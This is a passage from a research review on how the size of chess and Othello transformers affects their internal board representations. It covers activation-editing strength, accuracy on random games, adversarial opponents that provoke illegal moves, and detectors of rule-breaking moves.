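Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last of 12 layers, though. Davis and colleagues' model has the same depth, width and notation, and edits to its late layers also worked less well. A model could use its board at layers 3 to 7 and still pass this test with a probe at layer 12. The test also doesn't edit the model, and moves that confuse the probe may lead to more familiar positions than random moves do. All of Balogh and Jelasity's models have the same shape, so they can't show whether use of the board changes with size.

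### Comparing edits across sizes

Comparing how well an edit works in two models is harder than showing that it works in one. An edit that is too weak leaves the original move in place, and one that is too strong makes the model produce nonsense. If the same strength suits one model but not the other, the difference in their results reflects the choice of strength.

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested 41 strengths over the first 25 moves of 500 chess games. With a suitable strength, about 92% of the probability went to legal moves, but outside a narrow range the result was much worse. The best strength also changed during the game, approximately as

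H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

where x is the move number and H(x) is measured relative to the length of the normalised activation vector. The formula gives about 0.56 for x = 1 and 0.30 by x = 5. Two studies that sample different stages of the game could therefore get different results from identical models and edits.

A wider model needs a stronger edit to change its activations by the same proportion. If the entries of the activation vector have a typical size of 1, the vector's length is about the square root of the width, or 23 at a width of 512 and 32 at a width of 1,024. An edit of length 2 is then almost 9% as long as the narrower model's vector and just over 6% as long as the wider one's. The wider model might seem to depend less on the board it encodes only because the edit is relatively smaller.

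Depth has a similar effect, because every layer adds to the residual stream. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) found that activation vectors grew longer across the layers of two language models and that later layers needed stronger edits. Models of about the same size can also need very different edit strengths. Llama-8B responded best to strengths between 5 and 25, while Qwen-7B needed 100 to 250.

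Davis and colleagues' method accounts for width but perhaps not for this growth with depth. They make each edit half as long as the activation vector after LayerNorm, a standard step that rescales vectors to a similar length before a layer processes them. Before any learned adjustment, the rescaled vector always has length √d, about 28 in their model, so each edit stays about 14 long. The vector being edited may keep growing, so late edits may be relatively weaker. This could explain part of the decline after layer 7, but probably not all of it, because Hazineh and colleagues set the whole board to a target value and still saw no effect in the last layers.

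The number of edited layers also matters. Editing half the layers changes 4 in an 8-layer model and 8 in a 16-layer one, and several small edits can add up. Karvonen found that edits should generally be weaker when more layers are edited. A deeper model also has more layers after the edit in which it could use the transcript to restore the deleted piece.

Studies of general-purpose language models disagree about whether larger models are easier to steer. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that adding a vector changed behaviour less in larger models, and suggests that the additional computation after the edit may overwhelm its effect. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found the opposite in Pythia. The number of concepts it counts as steerable rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, and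 the average effect grew about 3.4-fold. Both studies measure how well a particular method changes a model's behaviour, so neither shows how much larger chess models use the boards they encode.

Researchers could make edits more comparable by choosing their strength based on their effect on the probe. Karvonen adjusted each edit until the probe's raw score for the deleted piece was −10. This worked 1 or 2 points worse than a single well-chosen strength, but it might be fairer across sizes because it doesn't depend on the length of the activation vector. Researchers would still have to check that an equal change in the probe's score removes an equal share of what each model encodes.

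### A comparison without edits

Another approach tests, without edits, whether a model's preferences change with the position. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games without checks, then tested them on positions where the king is in check. They compared pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves, one legal only in the first position and the other legal only in the second.

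A model that did not use the position would rank the same move higher in both positions of a pair, so it could never get both right. The model with 9.7 million parameters ranked the legal move higher in both positions in 65% of pairs, and the model with 163 million did so in 78%. Models trained on games that included checks scored between 93% and 97%.

The larger model's advantage here is much clearer than in Karvonen's edits, and no choice of edit strength can explain it. The advantage would not have shown up in overall move prediction. When the king was in check for the first time, models of every size trained without checks ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of games.

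Marosi and Antal compared models by parameter count and trained one of each size, so the result doesn't separate depth from width or show how much of the difference is due to chance. It also doesn't show what the models rely on. The two positions in a pair come from different transcripts, so a larger model might use cues in the recent moves instead of the board that a probe decodes. A direct test would be to edit the model's activations to remove the piece that makes one of the moves illegal. If the model relies on its encoded board, it should then be more likely to play that move.

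## Does the advantage of size survive unusual positions?

Many chess games share the same arrangements of pieces. They often follow well-known openings, and after White castles kingside, the king often stays on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2. A network can therefore label many squares correctly by learning which arrangements are common, without following the moves. A larger network can store more of these patterns. If that is the main benefit of extra layers or width, the larger network should lose its advantage in unfamiliar positions.

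Games of random legal moves test whether the advantage of size holds in unusual positions, because they follow the rules of chess but not the habits of human players. Kings end up in the middle of the board, and queens are given away. A network that tracks every move from square to square should still locate the pieces correctly, while one that relies on typical arrangements should often be wrong.

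Game results can't show whether the advantage of size survives unusual positions. Karvonen's larger model lost nearly all its lead over the smaller one after 20 random moves, but partly because it was imitating weak players. A better test would measure how accurately each model tracks the board.

### The same rules without the habits

*Chess-World-Model*, by Walker and Lyons, includes the most thorough test of this kind. Their models read a game in UCI notation and output the full game state after every half-move as 75 labels. These cover the 64 squares, the side to move, the castling and *en passant* rights, the move number, and the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. A state counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right, which is a stricter measure than exact-board accuracy.

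The models trained on 10 million Lichess games from March 2025. Walker and Lyons tested them on three sets of 10,000 games. The first contains games that people played in April 2025. The second contains games in which a program chose every move at random from the legal ones until the game ended. These random games last 328 half-moves on average, compared with 69 for the human games, so the third set contains the same random games cut to the lengths of the human ones.

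Walker and Lyons compared four architectures, a transformer and three recurrent networks (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet), each in four sizes from 1 layer of width 128 to 6 layers of width 512. For each architecture at each size, they tried 108 combinations of training settings before the final, longer runs. Their comparison therefore largely avoids a weakness of Karvonen's, which used the same learning rate for both models.

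The table shows how often the transformer got the whole state right.

| Layers × width | Parameters (millions) | Human games | Random games cut to human lengths | Random games in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 3.13 | 26.69% | 12.38% | 2.63% |
| 2 × 256 | 7.83 | 74.44% | 39.10% | 8.58% |
| 4 × 384 | 18.05 | 99.86% | 92.51% | 59.45% |
| 6 × 512 | 36.66 | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |

With 4 layers, the four architectures score 99.85–99.94% on human games but 92.51–98.06% on random games of the same length. With 6 layers, they score 99.95–99.99% on human games and 96.60–99.03% on random games.

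Counting whole games makes the difference easier to see. The 6-layer transformer got every state right in 99.61% of the human games, 76.62% of the random games of equal length, and only 4.87% of the full random games.

### Better tracking or better guessing

The advantage of size survives in random games, at least for models that are taught the board. Larger models did better on these games at every step up in size, in all four architectures. Knowledge of human habits can't easily explain this, because random games don't follow them. Going from 4 to 6 layers cut the transformer's errors on the shortened random games from 7.49% of states to 2.62%, nearly a threefold reduction. On human games, its errors fell by a similar factor, from 0.14% to 0.04%.

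However, the relative gap in errors between familiar and unfamiliar games also grows with model size. The smallest transformer makes 1.2 times as many errors on the shortened random games as on human ones. The ratio is 2.4 for the 2-layer model and more than 50 for the two largest. The larger models evidently learned something that helps much more with human games than with random ones.

Walker and Lyons suggest that scale can hide poor state tracking because larger models learn shortcuts that work on familiar games. Their data clearly support part of this claim. Once models score above 99.8% on human games, those scores are a poor guide to how well they handle random play. With 4 layers, the transformer and SLiCE score about the same on human games (99.86% and 99.85%), but SLiCE leads by almost two percentage points on the shortened random games. A 4-layer Gated DeltaNet with 17 million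 parameters also beats the 6-layer transformer on those games, 98.06% to 97.38%, although it has less than half as many parameters and scores slightly lower on human games.

The larger models seem to learn a rule-based update that handles most moves correctly, and familiar patterns seem to help them avoid or correct its mistakes. If they had no such update and only guessed, their accuracy on random play should not keep rising towards 100%. Increasing the size could improve both the update and the models' knowledge of patterns, and both would raise accuracy on human games.

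Random games may also be harder to track, even for a model that never guesses. A king that would stay on g1 in a human game can make a dozen moves in a random one, so some of the gap could come from a limit on how many moves of a piece the model can follow. Comparing squares whose pieces have moved equally often in human and random games would show how much of the gap remains.

Memorisation is not a good explanation for the high scores on human games. Walker and Lyons searched the training data and found the exact sequence of moves leading to about 17% of the positions in the human test set. On the remaining positions, the 6-layer transformer still got 99.95% of states right. The model could still use patterns that many games share.

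They also checked that every move in the full random games appears somewhere in the training data, so no token is new to the models. But some moves are much rarer in training than in the test. When a pawn reaches the last rank, people almost always promote it to a queen. Random play picks each of the four possible pieces equally often, so three-quarters of its promotions are to a rook, bishop or knight. The test therefore includes rare moves as well as unfamiliar positions, and a larger model may learn rare moves better without being better at following long chains of moves.

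### Why the long games are harder to interpret

The transformer's full-state score of 72.93% on the full random games understates how well it tracks the pieces. It gets all 64 squares right in 81.25% of states and both counters right in 84.85%. The gap between board and full-state scores is larger for the 6-layer Gated DeltaNet, which gets more whole boards right than the transformer (87.44%) but has a much lower full-state score (61.19%) because it often gets the counters wrong. Architectures or sizes can therefore rank differently by full-state score than by board score.

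The 6-layer transformer's accuracy falls steadily as the random games go on:

| Half-moves played | Whole state correct | Single labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 99.99% | 100.00% |
| 80–100 | 89.75% | 99.85% |
| 160–180 | 79.95% | 99.68% |
| 240–260 | 72.82% | 99.56% |
| 320–340 | 37.61% | 98.69% |
| 400–420 | 0.04% | 96.04% |

By half-move 400, almost no state is entirely correct, but on average only about three of the 75 labels are wrong. The move number is probably one of them, because it has passed 200 by then and the model has to pick it from a fixed list of labels. Very few human games last that long, so the model has had almost no chance to learn the labels for such high numbers.

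The earlier decline is harder to attribute to unfamiliar counters. Many human games last 80 to 100 half-moves, yet the transformer already gets one random state in ten wrong at that stage. Theorists expect transformers of fixed depth to get worse as games get longer, but the recurrent models also get worse. The accuracy of Mamba-3, the best recurrent model at this stage, falls from 100.00% in the first 20 half-moves to 96.01% between 80 and 100.

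### What changes between the sizes

Depth, width and the number of attention heads in the transformer (from 2 to 8 per layer) all increase together in *Chess-World-Model*, so it's unclear from the results which of them improves accuracy on random play. Researchers could use the public data and code to train a series of models with the same width but different depths.

The total number of parameters is also a poor guide to how much the models differ. Each move is a single token. The vocabulary has 20,482 entries, one for every combination of starting square, destination and promotion, plus two special symbols. The smallest transformer has a width of 128, so the vectors for these entries take up about 2.6 million of its 3.13 million parameters. Only 1,968 of the moves occur, so the model never uses most of these vectors.

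The layers themselves grow 96-fold, from about 0.26 million parameters in the smallest transformer to 25 million in the largest, while the total grows less than 12-fold. The steep improvement between the 3-million and 18-million models therefore reflects a far larger change in the layers, which do the tracking, than the total parameter counts indicate.

The biggest difference from Karvonen's experiment is that training directly rewards these models for labelling the board correctly. The results therefore show how well a network of each size can learn to track the game when that is its only task. A network that predicts human moves might stop improving its encoding of the board once further accuracy makes little difference to its predictions. If models that are taught the board still make mistakes on random games, models that have to infer it from human moves probably make more.

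Each final result comes from one trained network, so random variation in training could matter for the gap of less than one point between Gated DeltaNet and the larger transformer. It matters little for differences of 50 points between small models.

### Opponents that provoke illegal moves

Models that learn only from moves also do much worse in unfamiliar positions, even when they have a high rate of legal moves in ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity found this after training 24 models based on GPT-2 and 24 based on LLaMA. All the models had the same depth and width, so the study can't be used to compare sizes.

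The models differ in their training games and objectives. Three training sets contain random games, with 500,000, 2 million and 10 million games, and three contain games between people or chess engines. Some models learned standard next-token prediction, while others learned to spread their probability evenly over all legal choices. Half the models also had an extra output trained to predict the board state.

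Balogh and Jelasity then had each model play Black in 1,000 games. The opponent always made legal moves, and the model failed if it made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The most effective opponent looked one move ahead and chose the move after which the model gave the highest probability to some illegal reply.

One GPT-2 model, trained in the usual way on 16 million Lichess games, made legal moves 99.85% of the time on new games. The table shows how often it failed at least once in a game.

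| How the game began | Opponent moving at random | Opponent seeking illegal replies |
|---|---|---|
| Opening from the training games | 10.7% | 38–39% |
| 10 random moves by each player | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 20 random moves by each player | 36.0% | 78.5% |
| 30 random moves by each player | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The model fails more often as the starting position becomes less familiar. Balogh and Jelasity argue that it seems reliable in ordinary games because it predicts good moves as well as legal ones, which keeps the game close to positions it knows. The LLaMA model trained on the same games failed more often than this model from the familiar openings, in 22.9% of games against the random opponent and 65.9% against the stronger one. Two models of the same depth and width can differ a lot in how often they fail, so a comparison between sizes should use one architecture.

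A failure rate per game also depends on how long the games last. The GPT-2 model trained on 10 million random games failed in 67.3% of its games against random moves, even though it had learned from random play. Its games lasted about twice as long as those of the Lichess model, which gave it more chances to fail. No training game had more than 150 half-moves, and many models broke down suddenly beyond that length. A larger model that plays better might checkmate its opponent sooner and appear more reliable just because it makes fewer moves. Reporting failures per move, at each stage of the game, would avoid this problem.

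Comparing models with and without the extra board output tests whether a better encoding helps. On new games, the Lichess model trained to output the board got nearly every square right, while a probe fitted afterwards to the ordinary model got 97.0%. The rate of legal moves hardly changed, at 99.83% compared with 99.85%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that teaching a model the board has a negligible effect on whether it follows the rules.

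The results from unfamiliar openings are more encouraging. After 30 random moves by each player, the model that had learned the board failed in 34.3% of games against the random opponent, compared with 49.5% for the ordinary model. It also failed less often against the other four opponents. After 10 random moves each, their failure rates were much closer. Each model was trained only once, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference holds up, an accurate representation of the board matters most when familiar patterns no longer help, and tests on human games underestimate its value.

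Other results count against the idea that the encoded board drives the moves. One comes from the opponent, mentioned earlier, that tries to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. If a wrong board had caused the illegal moves this opponent provoked, most of them should have been legal on the board the probe read. Only 19.3% were legal on that board for the ordinary Lichess model, and 2.3% for the model that had learned the board. So in most failures, the model made a move that was illegal on its own encoded board.

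Balogh and Jelasity also calculated one direction of change in the last-layer vector that would improve the board reading and another that would improve the predicted move. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that the two outputs use separate parts of the vector. But both tests read the board only from the last layer, so earlier layers could still have used information about the board.

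Gaps in the model's knowledge of the rules could also explain some of the errors. Trying to move from an empty square, or to move an opponent's piece, clearly points to a wrong board. But some of the most common errors in every model were attempts to move a piece that was blocked or could not answer a check, and moves that broke other rules, such as jumping over a piece. Like the errors that Toshniwal and colleagues counted, these could come from either a wrong board or gaps in knowledge of the rules.

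### A small model that beats larger ones

Whether a position is unusual for a model depends on what the model learned from. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained three versions of KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model that receives a position and outputs a move. One version learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions, another from 54,681 positions in games between versions of Stockfish, and the third from both. Tang tested all three versions and ChessGPT on 600 positions from checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT is a 3-billion-parameter language model that other researchers had trained further on chess games and writing about chess.

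| Model | Parameters | Best move found | Legal move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, puzzles | 25 million | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, engine games | 25 million | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| KinGPT, both | 25 million | 84.6% | 99.5% |
| ChessGPT, base version | 3 billion | 27.9% | 83.7% |

The two KinGPT versions trained on puzzles found the best move about three times as often as a model 120 times their size. On 20 kinds of puzzle, the version trained on both sources got 70.3% of first moves right, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. This second comparison is less reliable because the two models attempted different samples of puzzles.

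Tang argues that pattern-matching largely explains high puzzle scores in models like these. The results show that a narrow model can reach a high score, so a high score alone is not evidence of a broad understanding of chess. They don't show how any of the models finds its moves. The test also favours the versions trained on puzzles, because the test positions, though new to them, came from the same database as their training positions.

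The version trained on engine games lacks that advantage. It has the same architecture as the others but makes an illegal move in most puzzle positions. Tang attributes this to the kind of positions it learned from. But this version also had less than 1% as many positions as the others and trained on each one thousands of times, so memorisation could account for much of its failure.

KinGPT receives the whole board as text, so none of its errors come from losing track of earlier moves. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* reports a more positive result for a 270-million-parameter model that probably didn't have to track earlier moves either. The study tested the model on board states and chess variants that never occurred in its training, and the model consistently made legal moves in the new positions. A transformer can therefore apply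 the rules well beyond familiar boards, at least at this size and when it doesn't have to work out the board from a transcript.

### Different routes to the same position

A probe checks one position at a time, and it can read two positions correctly even when the model treats them inconsistently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed comparing the continuations a model accepts after different sequences of moves. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, the model should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other.

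In chess, White can bring out the knight from g1 and then the one from b1, or do it in the opposite order. If Black plays the same move in between, the two games reach the same state, so the same moves are legal in both.

For the opposite case, suppose both sides advance their king's pawns two squares, then each moves the king forward one square and back again. The board looks as it did before the kings moved, but neither side can castle any more. A model that tracks the full game state should later accept castling only in a game where the kings have not moved.

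The test can reveal failures that a probe misses. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When they replaced even a small share of the network's moves with other legal moves, most of its games became invalid. A network trained on artificial games did not have these problems. This fits the chess results, in which a model can score highly on human games without a reliable method for following unusual ones.

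The test is hard to apply to models of different sizes because a language model gives every move some probability. Researchers have to choose the probability above which a move counts as accepted, and Balogh and Jelasity criticise the method for depending on that choice. With a threshold of 1%, a model trained on human games would appear to rule out many legal moves that people almost never play. A larger model that predicts human moves better would give these moves even less probability, so it could appear to have learned the rules less well.

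Even a perfect predictor of human moves could also give different probabilities after two move orders that reach the same position, because the order of the opening moves may reveal how strong the players are. Karvonen found that his models estimate player strength. The fairest comparison would therefore check only whether each model separates legal from illegal moves after both move orders.

*Tracking World States with Language Models* scores the position a language model reports by comparing its legal moves with those of the real position, so a misplaced piece counts for more if it changes more legal moves. The study found that language models lose track of the state over long sequences. Scoring the probes of Karvonen's models this way could show whether the half-point gap between the models affects legal moves or mostly concerns squares that have little effect on them.

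### Breaking the rules on purpose

Tests on random play use only legal moves. Cao and colleagues added an illegal move when testing Othello-GPT, to see whether its activations also reflect the rules that connect one board to the next.

They divided illegal moves into three types: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing it on an empty square without enclosing any opposing discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the other player. Averaged over 1,000 games, the total probability the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game but reached only 7.1% at move 58. Li and colleagues reported a much lower error rate, 0.01%, because they counted only the network's most probable move.

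Linear probes on layer 5 could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and separate the three types. These probes need labelled examples, so Cao and colleagues also built a detector that uses only the distance the activations move at each turn:

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

Here zₜ is the layer-5 activation vector after move t. They compared each distance with its average μₜ and spread σₜ at the same move in 2,000 legal games:

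gₜ = −(dₜ − μₜ) / σₜ

A high g means the activations moved less than usual. The detector's score at move t is the average of g over the four moves starting at t minus the average over the four moves before t, so it is high when the activations start to move less at t.

A random illegal move scored higher than a random legal move about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector worked best for moves that enclosed no opposing discs (about 76%) and less well for moves onto occupied squares (about 60%). Applying it to the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to about 75%. The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped a lot. Cao and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations would make the network break a rule.

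The detector could help compare networks of different sizes, because measuring each network against its own legal games removes the effect of width on vector length. Cao and colleagues studied only one size, so it is unknown whether larger networks respond more strongly to illegal moves.

A stronger response would also need careful interpretation, because the network never encountered an illegal move in training and its activations may reflect an unfamiliar sequence rather than a broken rule. Testing a network trained on human games could separate the two explanations, since some legal moves would be almost as unfamiliar to it as illegal ones. If the detector responded equally to those legal moves and to illegal moves in a small network, but mainly to illegal moves in a larger one, that would be good evidence that size had improved the network's grasp of the rules.
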